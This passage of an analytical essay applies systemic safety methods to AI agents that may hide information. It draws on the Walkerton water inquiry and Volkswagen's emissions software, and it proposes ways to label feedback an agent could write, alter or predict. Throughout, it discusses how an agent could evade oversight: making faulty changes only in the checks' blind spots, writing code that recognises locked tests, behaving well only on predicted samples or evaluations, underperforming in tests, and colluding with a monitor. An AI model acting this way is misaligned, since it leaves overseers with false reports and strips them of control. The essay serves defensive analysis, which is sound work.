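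Now suppose that all three checks miss the same 10% of faulty changes, perhaps those that spread a flaw across several files, and catch the rest. The second and third checks then catch nothing that the first one missed, and 1 faulty change in 10 gets through. The agent is the same as before, and the analyst has dropped only the assumption of independence. As long as the faults are random, no more than 1 in 10 can get through, because three checks together cannot miss more than the best of them misses alone.

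Real checks probably fall between these two figures, and some of the evidence comes from Leveson's own work. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested programs that different programmers had written separately for the same task. Each program was extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents, using 23 models, and also found substantial common failure.

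The overlap may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. They agreed more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, and also if both were accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Better models make fewer mistakes, so a stronger AI reviewer can still be worth having. But a company that uses one model to check another should not multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

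The last row of the table keeps the same checks but changes the assumption about the agent. In the earlier rows, the agent's faulty changes fell into the blind spot by chance, 1 time in 10. If the agent can recognise the blind spot and makes faulty changes only there, the checks miss them almost every time. If its recognition is imperfect and only 80% of its faulty changes fall there, the checks miss 80% of them.

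Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, use a formula that shows where each assumption enters. For two checks, A and B:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A is the probability that check A misses a particular case, and Q_A is the average of θ_A over all cases, weighted by how often each case occurs. The covariance, cov, measures how far the two checks tend to miss the same cases. If each check misses 10% of cases on average and they miss independently, the covariance is zero and the probability that both miss is 0.01. If they miss exactly the same 10% of cases, the covariance is 0.09 and the probability rises to 0.10. If the agent then acts only in those cases, both checks miss every case that occurs, so Q_A and Q_B rise to 1, the covariance falls back to zero, and the probability that both miss is 1.

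The 10% miss rate therefore depended on the mix of cases as well as on the check, and an agent that selects its cases changes the mix. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about intrusion detection, observe that attackers control the mix of attacks. They recommend measuring each detector separately for each type of attack, because an average can hide a type that the detector nearly always misses.

An agent that avoids the checks does not necessarily get a larger number of harmful changes past them. Suppose it has 100 opportunities to make a faulty change, of which 10 are in the checks' blind spot. If it takes all 100, the checks catch 90 and 10 get through. If it takes only the 10 in the blind spot, the same number get through, but the company has no reason to suspect a blind spot and loses the 90 catches that would have shown something was wrong with the agent.

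Analysts can still use probability when behaviour is deliberate. Some security specialists object that it cannot apply to a planned attack. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the system's owner does not know what is coming, even if the attacker does, and that probability is the right way to reason about the owner's uncertainty. They accept that the numbers may be educated guesses. An analyst can use even rough numbers to tell which of two designs is better, or which figure matters most.

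The formula also suggests that checks with different blind spots are worth more than additional checks with the same one. If no faulty change could get past all three checks, the agent would have no blind spot to exploit. Designers can pursue this deliberately by making each check strongest against whatever is most likely to get through the others, which Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity". Having a person closely inspect a random sample of changes would also help, because the agent could not tell in advance which changes the person would inspect.

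The last row does require an agent that can tell where the checks are weak. The hospital algorithm in Incident 124 could not have told where they were weak. An analyst who uses that row should have some reason to think the component can, for instance because it can read the scanner's code or has seen which of its earlier changes were rejected.

### Blame and explanation

Considering intent may look like a return to blaming a single component, a habit that systemic methods were meant to break. Investigators can stop at "the model had a goal" just as early as at "pilot error". That explanation may also suit the company, which can present its own poor decision about permissions as misbehaviour by the model.

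*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) applies an older distinction from the study of human error to AI agents. The *person approach* is to blame an individual and try to correct them through education, awareness campaigns or discipline. The *system approach* is to treat human error as "unavoidable but manageable" and change the surroundings so that errors become less likely or do less damage. For an AI agent, the person approach mainly means retraining the model.

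Bellay and colleagues want designers to pay as much attention to the connection between the agent and the system around it as to retraining the agent. Designers can restrict what the agent receives and sends, add tools that check whether its output is reasonable, and have a second agent look for steps that are harmless alone but dangerous together. This is good advice for most failures, whatever caused them.

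Bellay and colleagues also match twelve well-known causes of human error to counterparts in AI agents. For example, fatigue corresponds to a task with more context than the agent can process, and pressure corresponds to putting speed ahead of accuracy. Some apparent deception fits this scheme. In one of their examples, an agent has to carry out a five-step cyberattack, succeeds after only steps 1 and 5, and reports that it completed all five. They compare the agent to a person who feels compelled to report success on every prescribed step. An investigator who assumed deceit from the start could easily miss that explanation.

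However, none of the twelve counterparts is an agent that breaks a rule on purpose. Bellay and colleagues recognise intentional errors in people, including sabotage and deliberate neglect of safety policies, but they do not develop an equivalent for AI.

Analysts can fill this gap without returning to blame, because blame and causal explanation serve different purposes. Blame is for deciding who deserves a penalty or has to pay. A causal explanation identifies something that would have changed the outcome had it been different, and should help predict what will happen next. "The pilot was careless" is usually a poor explanation because the only evidence of carelessness is the accident itself, and it doesn't help predict what the next pilot will do.

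"The model had a goal" is a poor explanation if the analyst infers the goal from the one incident it is supposed to explain. It becomes useful when the analyst can name the outcome and predict that the component will reach it by another route if the company blocks the current one. An experiment can disprove that prediction without anyone having to decide whether the component is to blame. If the prediction holds, investigators still have to explain why training produced the tendency and why the company gave the component enough access to act on it.

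How a component adapts to a redesign is a system-level fact, and an analysis that leaves it out is incomplete. When the company locked the test file that the coding agent had edited, the agent found another way to pass. This second failure came from the agent's response to the lock, which is the kind of interaction where STAMP locates accidents. A supporter of the system approach might object that a goal belongs to one component, and that the analyst should be looking at everything around it. This objection would be reasonable if the component stayed the same when its surroundings changed.

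People adapt to redesigns too, and systemic methods have always had to allow for this. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that STPA already covers people who may deceive, though AI may deceive at a different speed and scale. FRAM has more difficulty with deception because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best.

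An agent can adapt without a plan. Bellay and colleagues describe how an agent may correctly reject an action that its policy forbids, then rephrase essentially the same action several times until one version gets past the policy. They attribute this to the instability of models that repeatedly read their own output. It is also some evidence that the agent may have a goal, since it reached the same outcome after its first attempt was rejected. Both explanations can be true, and in either case a filter that blocks only the original wording will fail.

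### A test for the proposed fix

The filter suggests a practical way to decide whether intent matters in a particular case. **Intent has to enter the analysis when the proposed fix would work against a random fault but not against a component that adjusts to it.**

To apply the test, the analyst first asks whether the fix would have prevented the loss if the component had malfunctioned or misread its instructions. The analyst then asks whether the fix would still have prevented the loss if the component could detect the fix and had other ways to reach the same outcome.

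| Proposed fix | Against a random fault | Against a component that adjusts | Does intent enter the analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanical speed limiter on a centrifuge | Works | Works, because no command can override it | No |
| A second speed sensor that reports through the same software | Works if one sensor breaks | Fails, because malicious code in that software could alter both readings | Yes |
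| A better training target for the algorithm in Incident 124 | Works | The algorithm has no means of adjusting | No |
| A lock on the coding agent's test file | Works against an accidental edit | Fails, because the agent can write code that recognises the test | Yes |
| New tests that another team keeps and runs on a separate machine | Works | Works unless the agent can reach or predict the tests | Only if it can |

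Stuxnet is a weaker example for Leveson's side than it first appears, because only one of the two centrifuge fixes works regardless of intent. The limiter works against both a broken sensor and a worm because it does not depend on any reading that the worm could falsify. The second sensor is a sensible response to a broken sensor, but it would give the operators false confidence if the cause was a worm.

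Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that information that cannot change a decision has no value, which supports the test. If the same fix is best whether or not the component has a goal, finding out whether it has one will not help prevent the next loss.

They also give an example in which the best decision does change. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, which would reduce the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would reduce the deaths at either to 200,000. If the attacker can learn nothing more, B is the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender should protect B heavily.

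Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would succeed. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker switches to A. Protecting only B is now expected to save 540,000 lives, and splitting the protection 576,000. The attacker's aim is the same in both versions, but the best defence changes because the attacker can now learn whether B would fail and switch to A.

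For the same reason, an analyst applying the test to an AI component needs to know what it can observe and what other routes are open to it. Those facts are often easier to establish than its goal, because they depend on permissions, tools and access to records. An agent that can read the monitoring rules and edit its own log has more room to adjust than one that can do neither, even if nobody knows what either would do with the opportunity.

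Brown and Cox describe another problem, in which a risk estimate makes itself wrong. If attackers learn which attacks the defender considers most likely and avoid them, those attacks never happen. A company can make a similar mistake with its monitoring rules. If faults are random, it is reasonable to remove a rule that has never caught anything. But if the agent can tell what the rule detects, the rule may have caught nothing because the agent avoids triggering it. In that case, removing the rule lets the agent do what the rule had been deterring.

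A fix that fails the second question can still be useful. The lock on the test file prevents accidental edits and takes little effort, but the company should not rely on it alone. It can look for a sturdier fix, such as the separately held tests, or investigate whether the agent has a goal of passing the tests. The investigation is most worthwhile when the sturdier fix would take a lot of work, because the lock might be enough if the company finds evidence that the agent only misread its instructions.

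The test fits the order of work that Young and Leveson recommend. Analysts can identify the losses, hazards and unsafe control actions before forming any view of intent, as long as they ask how the component might adjust to a fix before the company commits to it. This order also reduces the risk of defending against the wrong adversary.

The second question is harder because the analyst has to imagine how the component might respond, and it may find a route to the harm that nobody considered. A fix that removes the component's ability to cause the harm, as the limiter does, is therefore safer than one that blocks only the routes the analyst has thought of.

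## How earlier analyses treated people and software that hid information

Analysts have already applied systemic methods to accidents in which people gave false information to their supervisors. One well-documented case is the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada, in May 2000. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. The men who ran the wells had been inventing safety readings, and their manager hid bad test results from the health authority while the illness spread.

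### The Walkerton outbreak

In *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, O'Connor (2002), the judge who led the province's public inquiry, traced the bacteria to manure on a farm near Well 5, one of the town's three wells. The farmer had followed accepted practice, but the well was shallow, and 134 mm of rain in five days washed the bacteria into it through cracked rock.

Water operators add chlorine to kill bacteria, wait 15 minutes and measure how much is left, which is called the chlorine residual. The residual was supposed to be at least 0.5 milligrams per litre. If it drops to zero, something in the water is using up the chlorine, and the operator should shut the well and warn the town.

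The Walkerton Public Utilities Commission ran the wells, with Stan Koebel as general manager and his brother Frank as foreman. On 13 and 14 May 2000, Frank Koebel visited Well 5 and wrote down a chlorine residual of 0.75 without measuring it. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Events in Walkerton in May 2000*, a real measurement would very likely have shown that no chlorine was left. Staff had been making up most of these readings for more than 20 years.

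Stan Koebel had often made up readings too. During the outbreak he also began to hide test results. On 15 May he switched on Well 7, learned that it had no chlorinator, and left it running for four days. On 17 May a laboratory told him that samples of the town's water contained *E. coli*. On 19 May, as children were falling ill, the local health unit called him twice to ask about the water. He said it was okay and did not mention the test results or Well 7.

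He then flushed the pipes and added a lot of chlorine. On 20 May he gave the health unit chlorine readings from the pipes. The readings seem to have been genuine, and an official took them as a sign that the water was safe. Even accurate feedback helped conceal the problem, because the health unit did not know what had happened earlier in the week.

On 21 May, the health unit told residents to boil their water after a hospital confirmed *E. coli* in a patient. O'Connor estimates that 300 to 400 people would have avoided illness if Stan Koebel had told the truth on 19 May. Instead, Koebel had his brother rewrite the record for Well 7 to hide the missing chlorinator, though that well turned out not to be the source of the contamination.

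### How STAMP records a lie

Leveson analysed the outbreak with STAMP in an appendix to *Engineering a Safer World*. The analysis covers much the same points about each component as the CAST analysis of Flight 5191. It lists the operators' invented readings as inadequate control actions, alongside using too little chlorine, and doesn't mark them as dishonest. Its entries spread the explanation for the outbreak across the whole system.

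| Component | Inadequate control action | Flaw in its mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Invented chlorine readings and misstated where they had taken samples | Believed untreated water was safe to drink |
| Manager | Did not report bad test results when asked | Did not understand the risk from bacteria such as *E. coli*, or think the guidelines were a high priority |
| Elected commissioners of the utility | Relied on the manager to find and fix problems | Knew little about water safety and nothing of the operators' bad practices |
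| Private laboratory | Did not send bad results to the health authority or the environment ministry | Did not know the reporting guidelines and thought the results belonged to the client |
| Health unit | Did not follow up a critical inspection report from 1998 | Thought the manager was telling the truth |
| Environment ministry | Did not check that the utility had fixed serious deficiencies | Had a wrong picture of how well utilities followed the guidelines |

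Leveson explains the operators' behaviour mainly through their beliefs and circumstances. The bad practices began before Stan Koebel became manager. Residents complained about the taste of chlorine, and the staff themselves often drank untreated water at the wells. Ontario had licensed Koebel and his brother based on their experience, without an examination. Leveson concludes that the operators did not intentionally put the public at risk.

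Kim Vicente and Klaus Christoffersen reached a similar view in 2006, when they used the inquiry's report to test Rasmussen's account of accidents, the basis of AcciMap. They found that events in Walkerton closely matched the predictions of Rasmussen's framework. They identified causes at several levels, including physical conditions, the operators' unsafe practices, weak local oversight and provincial budget cuts. Some of the pressures had been building for 20 years, and people at each level had little feedback on how these pressures affected safety.

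The AcciMap study covers this gradual drift well, and drift is a good explanation for the invented readings. Skipping a measurement saved a little effort every day, and for years nothing bad seemed to follow. Drift is a weaker explanation for why the manager, Stan Koebel, hid a particular set of results between 17 and 23 May from people who were asking about them. STAMP is better here because it records what each party believed about the others, including the health unit's belief that Koebel was honest. An AcciMap can include beliefs too. *Introduction to AcciMap*, which draws on Vicente and Christoffersen among others for its examples, lists both violations and false perceptions under the activities and conditions of the people involved. But an analyst using AcciMap has to think of adding the belief, whereas STAMP prompts the analyst for it at every component.

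### What the men's beliefs do not explain

The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators* separates the long-standing bad practices from the behaviour of the manager, Stan Koebel, during the outbreak. The operators' beliefs, their poor training and mixed messages from the ministry help explain those practices. When counsel asked why staff routinely mislabelled water samples, Stan Koebel answered "complacency" and Frank Koebel said he "didn't need the aggravation". The inquiry found that none of this explained why Stan Koebel withheld the test results. He did so to hide the fact that Well 7 had run without chlorine.

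In the account of events, Leveson also reports that Stan Koebel wanted nobody to find out about Well 7, and that he did not know how dangerous *E. coli* was. Only the ignorance reappears among the flaws in his mental model. The motive does not fit there, because wanting to hide something is not a false belief. Leveson says the analysis covers each component's goal as well as its actions, model and feedback, but the goals in the diagrams are the safety duties that others had assigned, and Koebel's own goal of keeping Well 7 hidden does not appear.

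Only some remedies depend on why a person hid information. O'Connor thinks Stan Koebel did not realise that people could die, so better training might have persuaded him to speak up. Training would not have worked on a manager who understood the danger and still put his job first. A rule that laboratories must send bad results straight to the health authority would have worked in either case, because the manager could not have stopped the report. O'Connor found that such a rule would have brought the warning forward to 19 May at the latest.

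Direct reporting would still have relied on samples that the utility's staff chose and labelled. The bottle marked "Well 7 treated" on 15 May probably came from the utility's workshop, near Well 5, so a report from the laboratory would have revealed the contamination but attributed it to the wrong well. Continuous monitors at Well 5, with an alarm and probably an automatic shut-off, would also have avoided this problem, and O'Connor concludes that they would have prevented the outbreak.

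### Why the deception went unnoticed

The systemic analyses were strongest in explaining why so many people accepted false information for so long. Much of the oversight depended on asking Stan Koebel. The laboratory sent its results only to him. When the commissioners read the critical 1998 inspection report, they accepted his word that he would deal with it. Between January and April 2000, the utility's previous laboratory warned the ministry five times about bacteria in Walkerton's water. Ministry officials telephoned the utility, heard that it was fixing the problem, and did not tell the local medical officer. The health unit assumed that someone would send it any bad results.

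Leveson compares the control structure as it was meant to work with the one that existed in 2000, by which time many of the feedback loops had disappeared. The province had stopped testing water in its own laboratories in 1996 without requiring private ones to report bad results. It had also laid off 900 of the 2,400 staff who monitored and enforced environmental rules. These changes removed ways of finding out that somebody was lying, though they did not cause anybody to lie.

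Some of the evidence was in the utility's own records. Nearly every chlorine reading was 0.5 or 0.75, and a real residual hardly ever stays the same day after day for a month. As early as 1979, an inspector measured 0.3 at Well 5 where the staff had recorded 0.5. The nine readings inspectors took at the wells in 1991, 1995 and 1998 were all below 0.5 and averaged 0.27. But nobody had told the inspectors to check the daily sheets thoroughly. The inspectors also gave about a week's notice, and before the 1991 inspection Stan Koebel made sure the chlorinators were working, turned up the chlorine and had the pumphouses cleaned.

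Stan Koebel's deception failed when officials obtained information that did not depend on his answers. On 20 May, an employee who had heard about some of the bad samples anonymously called the ministry's emergency line. The call achieved little at first, because an official then rang Koebel, who gave a misleading reply. On 22 May the ministry asked for documents, and Koebel handed over the test results for the first time. The next day, the health unit's own samples came back positive.

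An analyst can use this part of the method on an AI agent with little change. For each supervisor in the control structure, the analyst asks where the supervisor's information comes from and whether the agent could have altered it. If a log, a summary and a status report all come from the agent, they amount to one source, much as the ministry, the commissioners and the health unit all relied on one man.

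At the Walkerton Inquiry, the province argued that the Koebels alone were to blame. O'Connor rejected this, although the inquiry's *The Role of the Ministry of the Environment* repeats that the utility's staff are responsible for their own actions.

### What the investigators could rely on

Both systemic analyses took their facts from the Walkerton Inquiry, so the analysts did not have to discover for themselves that Stan Koebel was lying or why. The inquiry's *The Process of Part 1 of the Inquiry* explains that the judge, O'Connor, could obtain search warrants, compel people to produce documents and make them testify under oath. Anyone who refused risked punishment for contempt of court. The inquiry heard 114 witnesses over nine months, and the government produced a million documents by the province's count.

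O'Connor could check the testimony of the manager, Stan Koebel, against other people's evidence and records Koebel had not written. Koebel testified that he had not yet seen the test results for the town's water when the health unit called on 19 May. The inquiry rejected this because the laboratory's manager had told him about them by telephone two days earlier and the faxed report had been on his desk since then. That same afternoon, he had told his brother that he was worried about contamination.

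The inquiry also inferred from his behaviour that he did not grasp how serious the danger was. Over the weekend of the outbreak he drank from a fire hydrant and a garden hose, and on 22 May he filled his daughter's swimming pool with town water. The inference is convincing because almost any parent can make it. The motive is just as familiar, since most people know what it is like to hide a mistake and hope to fix it before anybody notices.

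An investigator can compel a developer to produce an AI agent's records, if the law allows it, and can question the agent. But the agent has no reputation or liberty to lose by answering falsely. More importantly, the investigator doesn't have a lifetime of experience with similar agents. If a model gives its supervisors a false report and then acts as though the report were true, it may have been mistaken, or it may be keeping its story consistent. The swimming pool helped settle a similar question about Stan Koebel.

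### Volkswagen's emissions software

Walkerton's operators needed a week's notice to prepare for an inspection, whereas the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect a test by itself. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the software used signals such as steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect when a car was on a test stand. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the software made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

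In STAMP's terms, the regulator was a controller and the test result was its feedback. The software made that feedback false by changing the car's behaviour whenever the regulator tested it. Even if the sensors and laboratory equipment all worked perfectly, the regulator would still have a wrong process model of the cars on the road.

Volkswagen's test-detecting software looks very like an AI model that behaves well only when it recognises an evaluation, but the software had no goal of its own. The company's engineers could not meet the American emissions limits with the engine they had designed, so they wrote software to pass the test. It only followed their instructions. By the definition of concealment used for AI components, the company was concealing its emissions and used the software to do it.

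The way the scheme adapted also shows that people at Volkswagen, rather than the software, had the aim of deceiving regulators. In 2014 researchers from West Virginia University published road measurements from the year before that showed high emissions, and American regulators began to ask questions. The software could not respond to these questions. Volkswagen employees gave the regulators false explanations, and the company installed updated software that used the angle of the steering wheel to recognise tests more reliably. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, it admitted this and also admitted that employees had destroyed documents.

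The road measurements would have exposed the discrepancy no matter who was responsible, because they compared the cars' behaviour in a test with their behaviour in use. Finding the cause was a separate job, made easier because somebody had written the code deliberately. Investigators could look for the people who had ordered it and for messages about why. A developer could also deliberately train an AI model to look good in evaluations, so an investigator should check for that. But training can produce such behaviour without anybody asking for it, so failing to find a guilty engineer does not show that the behaviour was a chance result of one test.

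### From human deceivers to AI components

Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA is a reasonable basis for analysing AI partly because analysts already use it on systems that contain people. They say that humans and AI models are both "grown" rather than built to a plan, and that both depend on very large neural networks that outsiders cannot easily read. Both may also understand their own situation and deceive. They add that analysts have applied STPA to organisations, where a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know and can do far more than the executive.

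The Walkerton case supports this argument as it applies to the deceiver's surroundings, but gives less support to the idea that the method can explain the deceiver. Leveson could show how the lies got past the laboratory, the ministry and the health unit without any theory of Stan Koebel's character. But STAMP's categories left out his motive, which the inquiry supplied from sworn testimony and ordinary knowledge of people.

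Barrett and colleagues do not test the comparison between people and AI themselves. Their study leaves out people who deliberately subvert controls, and in one loss scenario they classify an AI system's unintended goals as a failure of the controller's process model. They also caution that the comparison has limits, because AI may differ from people in the speed, optimisation pressure and scalability of its deception. The Walkerton case helps show how much each difference could matter.

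Stan Koebel hid the test results from the health unit for six days. The delay did serious harm, but officials still had time to interview doctors, collect water samples and warn the town before the deception came out. An AI agent can take thousands of actions between human reviews. Barrett and colleagues expect unsafe control actions that involve timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent when a human controller is much slower than the AI. An independent check that takes two days, as the health unit's samples did, might confirm a deception long after the agent had finished its work.

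Training repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever scores well. If an undetected false report scores better than an honest one, training can make the model report falsely more often and more convincingly. The Koebels had no such training, and their invented entries were crude, with perhaps one small exception. A few days before the 1998 inspection, Stan Koebel replaced a dash in the records with a reading of 0.4, which made the sheet look more realistic than the usual rows of 0.5 and 0.75. He said a colleague had probably taken the reading and forgotten to write it down. An AI model could go through a very large number of such adjustments during training. A check that catches clumsy falsification, such as looking for repeated numbers, may be much less effective against a model whose training penalised it for failing that check.

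The Koebels could falsify the records of only one small utility. Operators in another town would have had to decide separately to lie, and each additional person who knew would have been another possible informant, like the employee who telephoned the ministry. A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model at once, and any tendency to deceive may be present in all of them. A copy that supervises another may also have the same reason to stay silent. People collude too, but they seldom have exactly the same training and inclinations.

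STPA is still usable despite these differences. An analyst can add faster checks to the control structure, or use a different kind of supervisor from the component it watches. But a method's success with human deceivers is not enough to show that controls of the same strength will work on deceptive AI components.

An investigator who has a stored copy of an AI model and its records can also try to re-run an incident approximately, and can repeat it many times with one fact changed. O'Connor could not do this with Stan Koebel to see whether he would have reported the test results on the afternoon of 19 May if Well 7 had never run without chlorine. However, a model that recognises the re-run as a test may behave differently.

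## Drawing the control structure when feedback may be false

In an ordinary control structure, the arrow for chlorine readings from Walkerton's operators to the ministry's inspectors looks the same whether someone measured the chlorine or made up the number. This rarely causes trouble, because the arrow only means that information can pass. When the system includes an AI component that may have its own goals, the diagram needs to show more. The extra detail comes from four decisions, which are easiest to take in this order: what the box labelled "AI" contains, whether the component is a controller or a controlled process, what information it has about its supervisors, and who writes each line of feedback.

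### What goes inside the box

A box labeled "AI" in a diagram can cover more or less of the system. The smallest version contains only the trained model, which takes in and produces text. A larger one adds whatever lets the model act, such as its tools, permissions, memory and standing instructions. The largest covers the whole deployment, including the automated monitors and the people who approve risky actions.

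The choice of what to put in each box matters because the diagram shows no arrows inside a box. If a monitor shares a box with the agent it watches, the diagram won't show that the monitor relies on a summary the agent wrote. If the box holds only the model, the analyst has to draw every tool separately, and the diagram soon becomes unreadable. For most agent incidents, a good starting point is to box the model with the tools it can use without approval. Monitors, logs and human approvers should stay outside that box because the analyst needs to find out how independent they are.

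*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* shows how much a diagram can change with the level of detail. The researchers modelled the same generic AI company twice. Their STPA has three controllers and shows the coding agent as a single box. Their other model, which they built from published safety documents and laws, has 15 controllers: six human roles, four pieces of infrastructure, and five AI systems that monitor the agent or review its code. They accept that other analysts would plausibly draw the company differently. An analyst can start with the small diagram and add detail to a box when something inside it matters to the loss.

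If the agent and its monitor run on the same underlying model, the analyst should write the model's name on both boxes. Otherwise, readers could take the two boxes to mean two independent judgements. In their own documents, AI companies recognise collusion between such a pair as a risk.

### Controller, controlled process or both

An AI system that adjusts the valves in a power station is a controller. A customer-service model that staff monitor and can switch off is a controlled process. Barrett and colleagues allow for both roles in their framework, which starts from a list of archetypes, general patterns of control that an analyst can match to a particular system:

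- People control an AI system directly, or control a larger system that contains one.
- An automated controller, which may itself contain AI, stands between people and the process.
- People remain the controllers but use AI to help them decide.
- Several control systems interact, either side by side or in layers that run from daily operations up to regulators.
- The same AI system has different controllers during its design, training, use and retirement.
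- Somebody or something is trying to subvert the controls.

Barrett and colleagues analysed in detail one simple pattern, in which human controllers supervise the ordinary operation of a process that contains an AI system. They left out AI systems that act as controllers and those that advise human controllers.

An agent with tools is nearly always both a controller and a controlled process. In the STPA of the AI company, the engineer controls the agent, and the agent controls the company's shared code. The analyst lists the unsafe control actions the agent could take as a controller, such as running commands that go beyond its task or continuing to write code after the engineer has told it to stop. The analyst also asks how the people above the agent could lose control of it. An analyst who draws the agent only as a controlled process will list the engineers' mistakes but leave out the agent's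 own unsafe actions.

Some agents also have control over their supervisors. Control arrows conventionally point down, but if an agent can edit its monitor's rules, or the tests that decide whether its work is acceptable, the analyst should draw that control action as an arrow pointing up. One of the eight hazards in the company study is that the system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, the monitoring tools or the training data. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if a company asks the agent to maintain all of the company's test code, including the tests for the agent's own work.

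### What the component knows about its supervisors

Every controller in STAMP has a process model, so the process model of an agent that works on a database needs to include what the agent believes about the database. If the agent may also hide information, the analyst should add what the agent knows about its supervisors: which outputs they check, how soon, and what they do when they find a problem. Barrett and colleagues recognise that an AI system may have its own model of the human controller, but most of their analysis concerns what the humans believe about the AI.

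An analyst cannot read these entries directly from a trained model. It is safer to record what information the component had than to guess what it believed. For the coding agent that edited a test and then wrote code to recognise it, the record might be:

- Its instructions said that the program had to pass the tests.
- It had read the test file.
- It had tried to edit the file again and found it locked.
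- It had permission to read the monitoring rules, but the log does not show that it did.

An investigator can check all of these. They also rule out some explanations, since an agent that had no information about a monitor can hardly have planned around it.

The diagram needs separate entries for a component's assigned goal and its possible goal. Leveson's diagrams of Walkerton had a place for Stan Koebel's official duties but none for his wish to keep Well 7 hidden. For the coding agent, the analyst could write "assigned: repair the program" and, underneath, "possible: pass the tests", with the evidence beside it. If there is no evidence of a possible goal, the second line should stay blank.

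### Who writes each feedback line

This decision takes the most work because the analyst has to note, for every feedback arrow, who produces the information, who passes it on, and how the AI component could affect it.

In a worked example by Barrett and colleagues, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag any sign of a bomb plot. The human controllers get feedback by inspecting samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and by comparing the agent's flags with bomb threats they hear about from other sources.

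The samples may not be independent of the agent, even though people read them. In one scenario, the agent changes the text of a conversation so that its decision looks correct. In another, it knows how the controllers choose their samples, predicts which outputs they will see, and behaves well only on those. The controllers then read genuine outputs but get a false picture of the rest of the agent's work. American regulators had the same problem with Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

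Reports from other sources are more reliable, because the agent does not write them and would find it hard to predict when one will arrive. But there may be very few, and some may arrive only after a bomb has exploded. The agency would therefore also need the samples, and should try to make them harder to predict.

A simple "yes" or "no" to whether the component can alter a line would miss the predictable samples. Five labels cover most cases.

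| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the component | The component composes the information | An agent's summary of its own work |
| Alterable | Something else records the information, but the component can edit, delete or delay it | A log in a folder that the agent can write to |
| Predictable | The component cannot change the record but can tell when somebody is checking | An evaluation that the agent can recognise |
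| Independent | The component can neither change the record nor predict the check | A surprise inspection using equipment the agent cannot reach |
| Unknown | Nobody has established which label applies | A log whose permissions the company has not disclosed |

The analyst must trace each feedback line back to its source, since information often passes through several people or components. Another hazard in the company study is that only automated components filter critical monitoring data before a human controller sees it. The corresponding requirement is that people can access data that automated systems have not filtered or interpreted. A human reviewer's report can have a similar weakness if the reviewer relied on the agent's explanation of its code.

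Analysts can assign the labels before forming any view of the component's intent, because even an honest agent writes its own summaries. The labels show where a false summary would mislead the agent's supervisors, whatever the reason it was false.

### What supervisors may wrongly believe

The next step is to ask which false beliefs the feedback would not correct. Barrett and colleagues list six ways human controllers can misunderstand an AI system, four of which concern its objective or its hidden abilities.

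| What the supervisors believe | What is true | Why testing did not correct them |
|---|---|---|
| The developers trained the model towards the right objective | The developers specified a slightly different objective, because the right one was hard to define | The tests could not tell the two objectives apart |
| The model pursues the objective it was trained on | The model learned a different objective during training | The model behaved as intended under test conditions |
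| The model's good behaviour in tests shows that its objective is right | The model behaves well when it is likely to be caught and pursues another objective when it is not | The model recognised the tests |
| The model is too weak to defeat the safeguards | The model has abilities that the supervisors do not know about | The abilities emerged unexpectedly, or the model deliberately did badly in the tests |

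AI researchers call the first of these errors outer misalignment, the second inner misalignment and the third deceptive alignment. The last two are more familiar from other technology. Supervisors may overrate a model and rely on it for work it cannot do, or conditions may change after testing without anybody noticing.

All four false beliefs in the table persist because of the same feedback line, the results of testing before release. The labels help show how to improve it. If the tests failed to cover situations where two objectives lead to different behaviour, the developer can add tests that do. If the model recognises tests, the line is predictable, and more tests of the same kind would only make the supervisors more confident in a false belief. For hidden abilities, the right response depends on whether the model lacked the ability when the developer tested it or had it and did not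 use it.

Barrett and colleagues also consider an AI system that receives a correct command and does not carry it out. It may understand the purpose of the system better than its controllers, pursue only some of the intended goals, or rank those goals differently. It may also have separate goals, and comply only when a command supports them or does not conflict with them.

These possibilities can call for opposite responses. In one version of the bomb-plot example, the controllers tell the agent to flag every use of a particular term. The agent learns that this would give the human staff too many false alarms to handle, so it does not comply. If the controllers notice only the disobedience and force it to flag the term, they make it more likely that somebody will miss a real threat. In another version, the agent has decided that one group is harmless and manipulates information so that the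 samples do not reveal the missing flags. The controllers would be right to overrule it, but they have no sign that anything is wrong.

Obedience can also be misleading. The agent may flag the right conversations only because its own judgement happens to agree with its instructions. It would then look like an agent under control until the controllers changed those instructions, when it might respond unpredictably. For each control arrow, the analyst can therefore record whether the component has ever obeyed a command that conflicted with its possible goal. If every order to stop has come after the agent finished its work, nobody yet knows whether it would stop halfway through.

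Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not try to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, or to settle whether anybody should train or deploy more capable systems. The framework treats a wrong goal as a reason supervisors lose control, but offers no way to correct the goal. It does not yet cover systems with several AI agents or AI systems that improve themselves. The gap on multiple agents already matters because at least one AI company has run research agents in parallel that share code and findings by design.

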